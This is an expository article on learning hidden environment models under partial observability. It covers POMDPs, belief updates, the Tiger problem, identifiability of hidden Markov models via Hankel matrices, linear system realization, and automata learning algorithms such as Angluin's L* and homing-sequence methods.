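# Learning world models under partial observability: when a hidden environment can be recovered, by which algorithms, and how much of it an agent needs

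## Hidden states, beliefs and what it means to recover a model

A world model is anything that predicts what an environment will do when an agent acts in it. Learning one is fairly simple when the agent can always see the full state of its environment: it tries each action in each state and counts how often each result follows. Often, though, the agent sees only part of the state, which is called partial observability. For example, a robot may see a corridor that looks like several others in the building, or a doctor may see a fever that many illnesses could cause. Researchers study when an agent, or an onlooker with the agent's records, can work out the hidden environment from such signals. They also study which algorithms can do this, how much data and computation they need, and how much of the environment an agent has to know to act well.

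### The POMDP and the belief state

Nearly all of the theory uses one formalism, the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It came out of operations research, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, wrote the account that papers of 2026 still cite. A POMDP has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a finite set of observations, and three functions:

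- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
- O(s′, a, o) is the probability that the agent observes o after taking action a and landing in s′.
- R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. If the agent could see the state, the problem would be an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), for which standard methods find the best behaviour. In a POMDP the agent sees only the observations. Its history is the sequence of actions and observations so far.

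In the office building, an agent that reacts only to its latest observation would do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman point out in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* that even the best rule of this kind can perform arbitrarily badly. The agent therefore needs memory, but the history grows with every step, so the agent also needs a way to summarize it.

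The belief state does that. It is a list b with one probability for each hidden state, given the history. Suppose the agent holds belief b, takes action a and then observes o. Before the observation arrives, the probability of being in s′ is the sum, over every state s the environment might have been in, of b(s) times T(s, a, s′). Bayes' rule then multiplies this by the probability that s′ would produce the observation, and rescales:

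b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The denominator is the numerator summed over all s′, so the new probabilities add up to one. The formula uses only the old belief, the action and the observation, so the agent can discard everything earlier.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with four squares in a row from west to east. The third is a goal and the other three look identical. Moving east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends the agent west; a wall stops it at either end. The agent starts with a belief of one third on each ordinary square. After it moves east and does not see the goal, the belief becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the belief becomes 0.10, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. Although both observations were the same, the agent is now fairly sure that it is at the eastern end, because from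 the second square it would probably have reached the goal.

### The Tiger problem

Cassandra and colleagues used a smaller example in 1994 that the field still uses. An agent faces two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the door with the reward gives 10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening gives −1. Listening doesn't move the tiger, and it indicates the correct side with probability 0.85 and otherwise the wrong side. Opening either door resets the problem, with the tiger placed behind a door at random.

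There are two hidden states, so one number describes the belief: the probability b that the tiger is on the left. It starts at 0.5. Suppose the agent listens and hears the tiger on the left. The tiger has not moved, so only the Bayes step matters:

b′ = 0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

A second sound from the left gives

b″ = 0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.7225 / 0.745 ≈ 0.97

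If the second sound had come from the right, the belief would have gone back to 0.5. Each sound from the left multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by 0.85/0.15, or 17/3, and each sound from the right divides them by the same amount, so only the difference between the two counts matters. Twenty-one sounds from the left and nineteen from the right leave the agent with the same belief as two sounds from the left.

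Opening the right-hand door has an expected payoff of 10b − 100(1 − b), which is −45 at a belief of 0.5, −6.5 at 0.85 and about +6.7 at 0.97. One sound is therefore not enough to act on. Kaelbling and colleagues computed the best policy for an agent that plays indefinitely and discounts later rewards. The agent listens until it has heard two more sounds from one side than from the other, then opens the door on the side with fewer sounds. When they lowered the reliability of listening from 0.85 to 0.65, the required lead rose to five.

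### Why the belief is enough

In the Tiger problem, the agent can replace its history with one number, its belief, and lose nothing. In any POMDP, the belief is a *sufficient statistic*. Once the agent has it, remembering more of its history would not tell it more about the present state or raise its expected reward. The POMDP can therefore be treated as an MDP whose states are beliefs. The reward for taking action a in a belief is the average of R(s, a) under that belief, and each possible observation after the action leads to one new belief. The best policy for this belief MDP, combined with a correct belief update, is the best policy for the original problem.

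The result is decades old. Cassandra and colleagues credit Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965) with the proof that the belief process is Markov, while the operations researchers Sawaki and Ichikawa credit the mathematician Dynkin with the proof of sufficiency. Kara and Yüksel's 2024 tutorial, *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, calls the result standard for problems with a fixed end and for a large class of discounted problems with no end.

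The update formula contains T and O, so the belief is only as accurate as the agent's model. An agent that wrongly took listening to be 65 percent reliable would wait for a lead of five and listen more times than it needed to. Kaelbling and colleagues assume throughout that the agent is given a complete and correct model, and learning is needed when the agent doesn't have one.

### Two things to recover

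An *explicit model* specifies the transition probabilities T and observation probabilities O of the hidden states. A *predictive model* gives the probability of future observations under any planned actions and need not include hidden states.

The Tiger problem shows how close the two can be. Let q be the probability that the next listen gives "left". It equals 0.15 + 0.7b, so it starts at 0.5, rises to 0.745 after one sound from the left and to about 0.83 after two. A program could store and update q in place of b. Its predictions about sounds would all be correct, and nothing in it would refer to a tiger. (Predictive state representations, a family of models from the early 2000s, build on this idea.)

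Recovering the explicit model takes one more step. Suppose an onlooker knows that there are two equally likely states and that listening is equally reliable in both, but does not know the reliability p. Two sounds in a row agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The onlooker can measure this rate without seeing the tiger, and finds 0.745. Solving for p gives 0.85 or 0.15. These two solutions describe the same model with the names of the states exchanged. Data cannot determine which name belongs to which hidden state, so an explicit model can only be recovered up to such a relabelling.

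For many purposes, a model only needs to predict observations. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) treats text environments as POMDPs and requires the learned state only to distinguish histories that lead to different observable futures, not to match the hidden state or its probabilities. A planner can also use a predictive model, as long as the observations show whether the goal has been reached.

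An explicit model has more uses than a purely predictive one. Zhang, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs*, stress that it does not depend on any one reward, so a user can plan with it for a new task, from any starting belief, without collecting new data. The user can also set a goal on a hidden state, which a purely predictive model does not represent.

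Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, compared rewarding observations with rewarding hidden states. A planner learned a small hallway and then had to stay in the middle, where the observations are ambiguous. In one version of the hallway, certain observations identified the middle. Rewarding those observations worked well, and with little data it worked better than rewarding the hidden state, because the transition estimates converged slowly. In a noisier version, the mix of observations was the same whether the planner was certain it was in the middle or had no idea where it was. A planner rewarded for observations therefore wasted moves on an action that reset its position. The planner rewarded for the hidden state behaved correctly once its transition estimates had converged.

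A model can also predict future observations correctly and still have the wrong transition and observation probabilities. In the same experiments, Shaw and colleagues found that expectation-maximisation, a standard method that alternates between guessing the hidden states and refitting the probabilities to those guesses, consistently settled on such models.

### Four questions about recovery

A failure like that can have two causes: the method may have stopped too early, or the data may fit more than one model. A model is *identifiable* if the distribution of the observable data determines it, up to a stated ambiguity such as relabelling. The Tiger problem is identifiable in this sense, but it would not be if listening were right only half the time. A model with a single hidden state, in which opening either door reveals the tiger with probability one half, would then give every sequence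 of sounds and payoffs the same probability as the true two-state model. Shaw and colleagues construct a less obvious example, two POMDPs with different transitions that produce the same observations under every sequence of actions.

Two identifiable models can take very different amounts of data to recover. The *sample complexity* of a task is the number of samples, whether steps or whole episodes, that suffices to reach a stated accuracy with high probability. For example, a learner might estimate the reliability of listening only from how often the first two sounds agree. At 85 percent reliability, the agreement rate is 0.245 above the 0.5 expected from pure noise, and about 17 pairs are enough to put that excess at two standard errors. At 55 percent, the excess is only 0.005, and reaching two standard errors takes about 40,000 pairs.

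Accuracy can refer to T and O, which is what Zhang and colleagues bound, or to behaviour. Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, use the behavioural kind. Write V(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π over one episode, and V_best for the highest value any policy reaches. A policy is ε-optimal if V(π) is at least V_best − ε. The *regret* of an agent over K episodes adds up its shortfalls:

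Regret(K) = Σₖ [V_best − V(πₖ)], for k = 1 to K

where πₖ is the policy it follows in episode k. An agent that never improves on a bad policy has regret that grows in a straight line, while the regret of an agent that learns should flatten out. Regret charges the agent for mistakes it makes while learning, which a count of samples does not. In the worst case the news is bad: Liu and colleagues cite a 2016 proof by Krishnamurthy and colleagues that finding a near-optimal policy can take a number of samples exponential in the length of the episode. The hard cases are those in which the observations say nothing useful about the hidden dynamics.

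Even with enough data, learning a model and planning with it can be computationally hard. Finding the best policy for a POMDP over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete even when T and O are known, and no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. Estimating T and O can also be hard. For some hidden Markov models, which are POMDPs without a choice of action, Mossel and Roch showed in 2005 that it is at least as hard as learning parity with noise, a problem that researchers widely believe to be intractable. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues needs only polynomially many samples on a broad class of POMDPs, but they say that it is computationally inefficient.

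An agent may not need the model at all. In the Tiger problem, the best policy needs only a counter that tracks which side the tiger has been heard on more often, and by how much. Working out that a lead of two is enough to open a door requires knowing that listening is 85 percent accurate, but the agent that carries out the policy stores neither that figure nor a belief. For problems with a fixed end, learners can sometimes reach near-optimal behaviour by estimating predictions alone. For problems that continue indefinitely, existing methods mostly estimate T and O, and Zhang and colleagues write that it "remains unclear" whether accurate recovery is fundamentally necessary.

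## Which hidden models the observations can tell apart (from 1956)

The question of what an outsider can learn about a hidden mechanism is older than the POMDP. Edward Moore's 1956 paper *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* studied it for deterministic machines with finitely many states. Each state has a fixed output, and each input moves the machine from its current state to one particular next state. An experimenter may feed in any inputs and watch the outputs, but may not look inside the machine.

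Suppose a lamp with one button has six internal states arranged in a ring. Each press moves it to the next state, and the lamp is on in states 3 and 6. An experimenter sees the lamp come on at every third press. A ring of three states with one lit state would behave the same way. Two states are *equivalent* if every sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from both. Here 1 is equivalent to 4, 2 to 5 and 3 to 6.

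The University of Cambridge's *Sequential Logic Simplification* gives a short procedure for finding equivalent states. It groups the states by output, then repeatedly splits any group whose members go to different groups on the same input. In the lamp, the dark states 1, 2, 4 and 5 start out together. A press lights the lamp from 2 and 5 but not from 1 and 4, so the group splits in two, and then no group splits further. Merging each group into one state gives the *reduced machine*, which here has three states. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) proves that no smaller machine has the same behaviour, and that any other machine of the same size and behaviour is the reduced machine with its states renamed. Experiments can therefore reveal only the reduced machine, up to renaming.

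Even an experimenter who knows the whole reduced machine may be unable to find out which state it started in. Suppose a device starts in state 1, 2 or 3, with its lamp off in all three. Button A lights the lamp from state 3 and takes states 1 and 2 both to state 1. Button B lights the lamp from state 1 and takes states 2 and 3 both to state 1. For every pair of states, at least one button tells them apart, so the machine is already reduced. But after pressing A first, the experimenter can never tell whether the device started in 1 or 2, and after pressing B first, whether it started in 2 or 3. The final state is easier to find. If the lamp is dark after A is pressed, the experimenter knows that the device is now in state 1. Moore proved that for every reduced machine, some experiment always determines the final state.

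### Hidden chains with random moves

A hidden Markov model (HMM) with only two hidden states can be impossible to recover. Suppose both states give heads with probability 0.6. Every observation is then heads with probability 0.6, independently of the earlier ones, whether the chain switches state at every step or never. A one-state model gives the same probabilities, so no amount of data gives any information about the transitions.

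In a larger model, two states with the same immediate output can still differ in where they lead. Blackwell and Koopmans (1957), in *On the Identifiability Problem for Functions of Finite Markov Chains*, studied a chain with four hidden states that outputs 0 in states 1 and 2 and 1 in states 3 and 4. They assumed that the two states in each pair differ in their chance of producing a 0 next. They also assumed that the next output depends on more than the last one, so that a 0 has a different probability after 00 than after a single 0, and after 01 than after a single 1. Under these conditions, eight probabilities, each involving sequences of at most four outputs, determine the probability of every output sequence.

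The onlooker then knows the distribution of the output, but not the chain. A four-state transition matrix has twelve free numbers, three in each row, and eight probabilities cannot determine all of them. Edgar Gilbert, who treated the general problem in 1959, found the same split: for such a chain, at most eight parameters affect the output, which leaves at least four that do not. These four come from the freedom to redefine the states within each pair. For example, an onlooker can replace states 1 and 2 with two different blends of them, adjust the transitions to match, and get the same output, as long as no probability becomes negative.

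Petrie let each state emit its observations at random, and in 1969 gave conditions under which the output does determine the model, up to relabelling of the states. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, list them:

- Every observation is possible in every state.
- In at least one state, all the observations have different probabilities.
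- The transition matrix is invertible, and the chain has a single long-run distribution.
- No hidden state is redundant, in a sense that the rank of the Hankel matrix, described below, makes precise.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A chain whose observations reveal the state violates the condition that every observation is possible in every state, but it can still be recovered by counting transitions.

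### The Hankel matrix

The Hankel matrix is a table with a row for every possible past and a column for every possible future. Each entry is the probability that the past occurs and the future follows. If the agent takes actions, the entry is the probability of the observations given the actions. The entries are defined without reference to hidden states, so an observer can estimate them by counting. Shaw and colleagues add that the agent must choose its actions without regard to what it has observed, for example at random, or the observer must reweight the counts to correct for the agent's choices.

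In a model with hidden states, the past affects the future only through the present state s. Each entry is therefore a sum over states:

H(past, future) = Σₛ Pr(past, state is now s) · Pr(future | state is now s)

The matrix H factors as H = F·G, where F links pasts to hidden states and has one column per state, and G links hidden states to futures and has one row per state. The *rank* of a matrix is the largest number of its rows such that none is a weighted sum of the others. The rank of a product is at most the number of columns in its first factor, so the rank of H is at most the number of hidden states.

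Listening in the Tiger problem, at 85 percent reliability, gives a small example. The corner of the table for pasts and futures of at most one sound is:

| Past | No further sound | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sound yet | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Left | 0.5 | 0.3725 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 0.5 | 0.1275 | 0.3725 |

The top row is the sum of the other two, and those two are not multiples of each other, so the rank is 2. Longer pasts and futures add rows and columns but do not raise the rank, because there are only two hidden states. If listening were correct half the time, the "left" and "right" rows would both be half the top row. The rank would then be 1, so a single state would be enough.

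Carlyle and Paz proved in 1971 that, conversely, if the Hankel matrix has finite rank r, a linear model with r dimensions reproduces it, and no smaller one does. Such a model, called a *weighted automaton*, has a start vector, a matrix for each possible observation and an end vector. The probability of a sequence is the product of the start vector, the matrices for its observations in order, and the end vector. A weighted automaton resembles an HMM, except that its entries may be negative.

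In the Tiger example an onlooker can build this model from the table. Take the four entries for pasts "none" and "left" and futures "none" and "left":

H₀ = [1, 0.5; 0.5, 0.3725]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Then write the same block with an extra "left" between past and future:

H_left = [0.5, 0.3725; 0.3725, 0.30875]

The matrix for hearing "left" is the inverse of H₀ times H_left:

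M_left = [0, −0.1275; 1, 1]

The start vector is the top row of H₀, (1, 0.5). Multiplying it by M_left gives (0.5, 0.3725), and multiplying again gives (0.3725, 0.30875). The first number in each pair is the probability of the sounds so far, and the second is the probability of those sounds followed by one more "left". All the predictions are right, although one entry of M_left is negative and so cannot be a probability.

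The tiger's actual rules give a different matrix for hearing "left", with 0.85 and 0.15 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A *similarity transform* relates the two matrices by M_left = P⁻¹·D·P, where D is the diagonal matrix and P is invertible. Any two smallest models of the same data are related in this way. If H = F·G = F′·G′, and both factorisations have inner dimension equal to the rank of H, then the columns of F and F′ span the same space. So F′ = F·P for some invertible P, and G′ must equal P⁻¹·G for the products to agree. Every invertible P gives a valid factorisation, and the Hankel matrix does not determine which one has columns that correspond to the real hidden states.

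A similarity transform does preserve a matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches certain directions. The eigenvalues of M_left are 0.85 and 0.15. Because the tiger stays put, these are the probabilities of hearing "left" in the two hidden states, and the onlooker has recovered them, up to relabelling, from the sounds alone. When the hidden state moves, the eigenvalues of such a matrix mix transition and observation probabilities, and finding P takes more work. (With a finite amount of data the table itself is only approximate, which the spectral algorithms of the 2000s had to deal with.)

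### The parallel in linear systems

Control engineers reached the same structure from a different starting point. Their basic model has a state x, an input u and an output y, all real numbers or vectors:

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t),  y(t) = C·x(t)

Around 1960 Rudolf Kalman defined two properties of such a system. It is *controllable* if some sequence of inputs can bring the state from zero to any value, and *observable* if the outputs over time determine the starting state. For example, if the system is a set of hidden water tanks with a gauge that shows the total volume in the tanks connected to it, a tank that no pipe feeds makes the system uncontrollable, and a tank that the gauge does not reach makes it unobservable. Kalman showed that a system has the smallest possible state for its behaviour exactly when it is both controllable and observable. *Optimal Approximate Minimization of One-Letter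 Weighted Finite Automata* (2023) sets out the same result for weighted automata, where the two properties require F and G to have rank equal to the number of states.

Ho and Kalman published a method in 1966 for building the smallest system from its responses:

1. Start with the system at rest, apply one unit of input, and record the outputs h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on. In terms of the hidden matrices, hₖ = C·Aᵏ⁻¹·B.
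2. Arrange them in a table whose entry in row i and column j is hᵢ₊ⱼ₋₁. This is a Hankel matrix, and its rank is the number of state variables needed.
3. Factor the table into a state-to-output part and an input-to-state part, as thin as the rank allows.
4. Take C from the first row of the state-to-output part and B from the first column of the input-to-state part.
5. Write the table again with every entry one step later. It equals the same two factors with A between them, so multiplying by the inverses of the factors leaves A.

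Suppose one unit of input puts a litre of water into each of two tanks. Each minute, one tank keeps 90 percent of its water and the other keeps 40 percent. The gauge shows the total, and its first four readings are 2, 1.3, 0.97 and 0.793. The table is [2, 1.3; 1.3, 0.97], and the shifted table is [1.3, 0.97; 0.97, 0.793]. Taking the table itself as one factor and the identity matrix as the other gives A = [0, −0.36; 1, 1.3]. The eigenvalues of A are 0.9 and 0.4, the fractions the tanks keep, although A doesn't look like a pair of leaking tanks. The model also correctly predicts a fifth reading of 0.6817. If both tanks had kept 90 percent, the table would have had rank 1 and the method would have returned a single tank.

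De Schutter's *Minimal State-Space Realization in Linear System Theory* surveys later algorithms of this type. The theory also covers systems that switch between several linear rules. *Discrete-time polynomial systems with inputs and outputs* (2026) cites results that a model of such a system exists if a generalised Hankel matrix has finite rank, and that the smallest models are unique up to a change of basis.

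### Finite rank without a hidden Markov model

A linear system is still a valid linear system after a change of basis, because its state can be any list of real numbers. But a hidden Markov model has to consist of probabilities, and for some processes no basis makes all the numbers non-negative.

A process can have a Hankel matrix of finite rank even though no finite hidden Markov model produces it. Suppose a device ticks some number of times, rings, and starts again, and the probability of exactly n ticks is proportional to (1 − cos n)/2ⁿ, with the angle in radians. The three quantities 1/2ⁿ, cos n/2ⁿ and sin n/2ⁿ are enough to track the process, and one fixed matrix updates them at each tick, so the Hankel matrix has rank 3. The chance that the next event is a ring, given the number of ticks so far, rises and falls with a period of 2π, or about 6.28 ticks, and because 2π is irrational the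 pattern never repeats exactly. In a model with finitely many hidden states, that chance would have to settle, as the ticking went on, into a constant or a pattern that repeats after a whole number of ticks, so no such model can produce this process. Fox and Rubin found the original example of this kind, and *Some Regular and Non-regular Functions of Finite Markov Chains* (Dharmadhikari and Nadkarni, 1970) expanded it into a class.

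In 1965, Alex Heller had given the exact condition for a model with finitely many hidden states to exist. Each hidden state corresponds to a complete forecast of the future, and the forecast after any history is a weighted average of the hidden states' forecasts. The forecasts for all possible histories must therefore fit inside a shape with finitely many corners, one for each hidden state, and updating any forecast in the shape on a new observation must give another forecast in the shape. In the ticking device, the forecasts move around a closed curve without ever returning to the same point, and no shape with finitely many corners meets both requirements. The theorem covers every case, but *Approximation of stationary processes by Hidden Markov Models* notes that it does not help to construct the model.

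This matters less for an onlooker who already knows that the data come from a finite hidden model, since that rules out the ticking device. But the rank may still be smaller than the number of hidden states needed. According to *Equations for hidden Markov models* (2009), a process of rank 2 always has a hidden Markov model, but the model may need up to twice as many states as there are possible observations. Moore's method of merging states also does not always give the smallest hidden Markov model. In *A Counterexample to Aggregation Based Model Reduction of Hidden Markov Models*, Kotsalis and Shamma built a model that has a smaller equivalent which no merging of its states can produce. Finding the smallest linear model takes polynomial time, but Kiefer and Wachter proved that the same problem is NP-hard for probabilistic automata, which are closely related to hidden Markov models and have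 non-negative entries.

### Almost every model

Although recovery can fail in all these ways, Allman and colleagues proved that it nearly always succeeds for hidden Markov models, and from short stretches of data. Take a model with r hidden states and κ possible observations, in its long-run distribution, and suppose the onlooker knows r. For almost all parameter values, the distribution of 2k + 1 consecutive observations determines the transition and observation probabilities up to relabelling, provided that

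C(k + κ − 1, κ − 1) ≥ r

The left side is a binomial coefficient that counts the different tallies k observations of κ kinds can produce. With ten hidden states and two possible observations, k has to be 9, so the onlooker needs the distribution of 19 observations in a row. With four possible observations, the onlooker needs the distribution of only 5 in a row, and with ten, only 3.

Given the hidden state in the middle of the stretch, the proof uses the independence of three groups of observations: the k before that state, the one made in it, and the k after it. Their joint distribution is therefore a three-way table, and a theorem of Joseph Kruskal gives a sufficient condition for such a table to have only one decomposition into hidden classes. Each group has a matrix with one row per hidden state, containing the probabilities of the group's observations given that state. For each matrix,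 let I be the largest number such that every set of I rows is linearly independent. The decomposition is unique, up to relabelling the hidden states, if the three values of I add up to at least 2r + 2.

Splitting the observations into three groups removes the ambiguity of the similarity transform. The Hankel matrix is a two-way table, the product of two factors, and any invertible matrix can be inserted between them along with its inverse. A three-way table has a third factor, and this freedom disappears under Kruskal's condition, which requires the Kruskal ranks of the three factors to sum to at least 2r + 2. In the proof, the factors for the groups before and after the middle observation each have Kruskal rank r, so the middle factor needs a Kruskal rank of at least 2. It has this rank exactly when no two hidden states give the same distribution of immediate observations.

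"Almost all" here means that the exceptions satisfy certain polynomial equations, whose solutions have zero volume in the space of parameters. In the two-state chain, for example, the two probabilities of heads define a point in a square, and the transitions are unrecoverable when that point lies on the diagonal, where the probabilities are equal. The diagonal has no area, so a point drawn at random from the square misses it with probability one. Near the diagonal the model is identifiable, but recovering it takes a great deal of data, as with listening at 55 percent reliability.

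Real environments are not drawn at random. Two identical corridors give the same observations because someone built them that way, which puts the model on the diagonal. In the Tiger problem, opening a door resets the tiger wherever it was, so the rows of that action's transition matrix are equal and the matrix is not invertible. Locks, games and maps have many moves that always succeed and many states that look the same. Being able to act does not always help, since Shaw and colleagues built a pair of POMDPs that are indistinguishable.

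Anyone with a structured model therefore has to ask whether that particular model is identifiable. Zubia and Jansen (2026) showed in *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification* that an algorithm can always answer this for finite hidden Markov models using memory polynomial in the size of the model's description, though it may take very long. When a few shared parameters set the model's probabilities, the question is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has no real solution, even with only two possible observations.

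## Learning a hidden machine by experiment, and when it is intractable (1967 to 2005)

When the observable data determine a model, a learner still needs a procedure for finding it. E. Mark Gold defined a goal for such a procedure in *Language identification in the limit* (1967). A learner receives an endless stream of facts about an unknown machine, each giving an input sequence and the output that follows, and guesses the machine after each one. The learner *identifies the machine in the limit* if it makes finitely many wrong guesses and then stays with a correct one. It need not know when it has done so.

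*Learning Algorithms*, by Björklund, Björklund and Martens, describes a simple method that works for machines with finitely many states, called identification by enumeration. The learner lists all machines in order of size and always guesses the first one that agrees with every fact so far. Only finitely many machines come before the true one, and each either behaves identically to it or disagrees with some fact that the stream will eventually contain. The guess therefore settles on a machine that behaves like the true one.

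The stream must include sequences that leave the lamp off as well as sequences that light it. If it includes only the ones that light it, an adversary can present the members of a small finite set until the learner guesses that set, then add a few more sequences until it guesses the larger set, and so on. The learner never stops changing its guess, although the sequences in the whole stream form one infinite set that a finite machine may well recognize.

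Enumeration is also too slow, since there are about 10²³ ways to fill in the transitions and outputs of a machine with ten states, two buttons and one lamp. In 1978 Gold proved that finding the smallest machine consistent with given data is NP-hard, and Pitt and Warmuth later proved that finding one only polynomially larger is also NP-hard. Without a limit on size, the task is trivial but useless, because a tree with one state for each beginning of a recorded sequence fits any data but predicts nothing beyond the recorded sequences.

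The problem is hard because the record has gaps, which the learner has to fill by guessing. Gold also showed that every finite machine has a set of facts, of size polynomial in the size of the machine, from which a fast algorithm can recover the machine. A learner that chooses its own inputs can seek out those facts instead of waiting for them to appear, as a passive learner must.

### Angluin's L* algorithm

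Dana Angluin turned this idea into an algorithm, L*, in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987). The learner can run a test, which means resetting the machine, entering a sequence and looking at the final output. It can also propose a complete model, and if the model is wrong it receives a counterexample, a sequence on which the model and the machine give different outputs. Angluin attributed the answers to a "teacher", who presumably knows the machine already. Blum, in *Learning finite state environments*, gives a more natural reading, in which the learner uses its model to make predictions and each wrong prediction is a counterexample.

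Suppose a box has a lamp, a red button and a blue button. The lamp is off at first. Pressing red toggles it, and pressing blue does nothing. The lamp is on exactly when red has been pressed an odd number of times, so the box is a parity machine with two states. The learner knows only that there are two buttons.

L* keeps an *observation table*. Each row stands for a sequence of presses and each column for an experiment to perform afterwards, and the entry is 1 if the lamp is on at the end. The upper rows are candidate states. The lower rows extend each candidate by one press. At first there is one candidate, the state before any press, and the only experiment is to press nothing more:

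| Presses so far | Nothing more |
|---|---|
| none (candidate) | 0 |
| blue | 0 |
| red | 1 |

The table is *closed* if every lower row matches some upper row. Here the row for red matches none, so pressing red leads to a state the learner has not yet listed. The learner makes red a candidate and tests its two extensions. Red then blue gives 1, which matches red, and red twice gives 0, which matches the start. Every transition now has a destination, and the learner proposes the correct model after five tests.

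In a two-state machine the lamp always reveals the state. The three-state ring from the previous section is harder, because its lamp is on only in state 3 and so doesn't distinguish states 1 and 2. The ring has one button and starts in state 1. The lamp is off after no presses and after one press, so the table is closed and the learner proposes a machine whose lamp never lights. Two presses light the lamp, so they are a counterexample. L* adds the counterexample and all its beginnings as candidates, then tests three presses and finds the lamp off (0).

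The rows for no presses and one press are both 0, yet one more press leaves the lamp dark in one case and lights it in the other. Angluin's word for this is that the table is not *consistent*: two rows agree, but their extensions by the same button do not. The learner repairs it by adding the experiment that exposed the difference:

| Presses so far | Nothing more | One more press |
|---|---|---|
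| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

The first three rows all differ, and the last matches the first, so the third press returns the machine to its start. The learner has found the ring using five tests and two proposals.

In L*, two sequences that lead to the same state of the machine have the same row whatever the columns are, so a machine with n states produces at most n distinct rows. Each counterexample adds at least one new distinct row, so the learner makes at most n − 1 wrong proposals. If there are k buttons and the longest counterexample has m presses, Angluin's version needs on the order of k·m·n² tests.

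Schapire (1991), in *The Design and Analysis of Efficient Learning Algorithms*, reduced the number of tests by doing a binary search on each counterexample. The learner replaces the first i of the counterexample's m presses with the sequence that names the state its model reaches after them, then enters the remaining presses. With i = 0 the machine gives its true output, and with i = m it gives the output that the model wrongly predicted. The output therefore changes somewhere in between, and the search finds such a change in about log₂ m tests. The presses remaining after the change are a new experiment that separates two states the model had merged.

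The University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* proves that this version needs at most n²(1 + k) + n·log₂ m tests for a machine with n states and k buttons, where m is the length of the longest counterexample. For ten states, two buttons and counterexamples of up to 100 presses, the limit is about 370 tests. Vaandrager's *Model Learning* reports that the most efficient algorithms in practical use still follow Angluin's set-up.

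### Learning without a reset

L* resets the machine to its start state before each test, which a robot exploring a building cannot do. In *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences* (1989, extended for a journal in 1993), Rivest and Schapire gave the first algorithms that provably work without resets.

A *homing sequence* is a sequence of actions whose outputs reveal the state in which the machine ends, whatever state it started in. In the ring of three, a single press is enough. After the press, the ring is in state 2 if the lamp stays dark, state 3 if it lights, and state 1 if it goes dark. Every reduced machine has a homing sequence, and Schapire shows how to build one of at most (n − 1)² actions when the machine is known.

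A homing sequence is weaker than a reset, because the learner finds out which state it has reached but can't choose that state. Rivest and Schapire therefore run a separate copy of L* for each output the homing sequence can produce. After each run of the sequence, the learner carries out the next test from the copy for the output it saw. All the tests in one copy start from the same state, and there are at most n copies.

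The learner doesn't know a homing sequence at first because it doesn't know the machine. It starts with the empty sequence and extends it when a contradiction appears. In the ring, the empty sequence shows only whether the lamp is on now, so the learner treats all dark moments as one starting state. It then finds that a press from "dark" sometimes lights the lamp and sometimes doesn't, so the lamp must be dark in more than one state. The learner appends the press that distinguished these states, and the resulting one-press sequence is a homing sequence.

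Each such repair increases the number of different outputs the sequence can produce, which can't exceed n, so the learner needs at most n − 1 repairs. If a copy collects more than n different rows without a contradiction, the learner picks two of them at random and repeats one of the tests on which they differ. Each attempt exposes a contradiction with probability at least 1/(n(n + 1)). When the number of buttons is fixed and the counterexamples are about n actions long, Schapire's best bound on the number of actions grows slightly faster than n⁵.

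The guarantee assumes that the learner can get from any state to any other. If it can't, it will eventually enter a part of the machine that it can't leave, and from then on it can learn only about that part.

### Locks and ciphers

Without counterexamples, a learner may have to try a very large number of input sequences. Ron and Rubinfeld (1997), in *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time*, recall an example that Angluin gave in 1981, a combination lock whose lamp lights only after one particular sequence of presses. With two buttons and a combination of 20 presses, there are 1,048,576 sequences to try, and until the learner enters the right one, it can't distinguish the lock from a box whose lamp never lights. On Blum's reading, this ignorance does no harm in the meantime, because a model in which the lamp never lights predicts correctly until somebody enters the combination. The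 later section on exploration covers how reward-seeking agents cope with such locks.

Ron and Rubinfeld showed that a learner does not need counterexamples when the machine has no such hard-to-reach states. They define the *cover time* C as the smallest number of steps in which a random walk, from any starting state, visits every state with probability at least one half. The learner makes one random walk of C·log₂(1/δ) presses, which visits every state with probability at least 1 − δ, and adds every prefix of the walk to the table as a row. If the walk visits every state, the table is missing none of them, and the learner only has to repair inconsistencies. A version with homing sequences works without a reset. The cover time is polynomial in the number of states for any map in which every move has a reverse move.

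The learner must know an upper bound on C, because no efficient test distinguishes a lock from a box that never opens. Trying random sequences to find a counterexample also doesn't work, even when the cover time is small. Rivest and Zuckerman built two different machines, both with small cover times, that a random sequence has only an exponentially small probability of telling apart.

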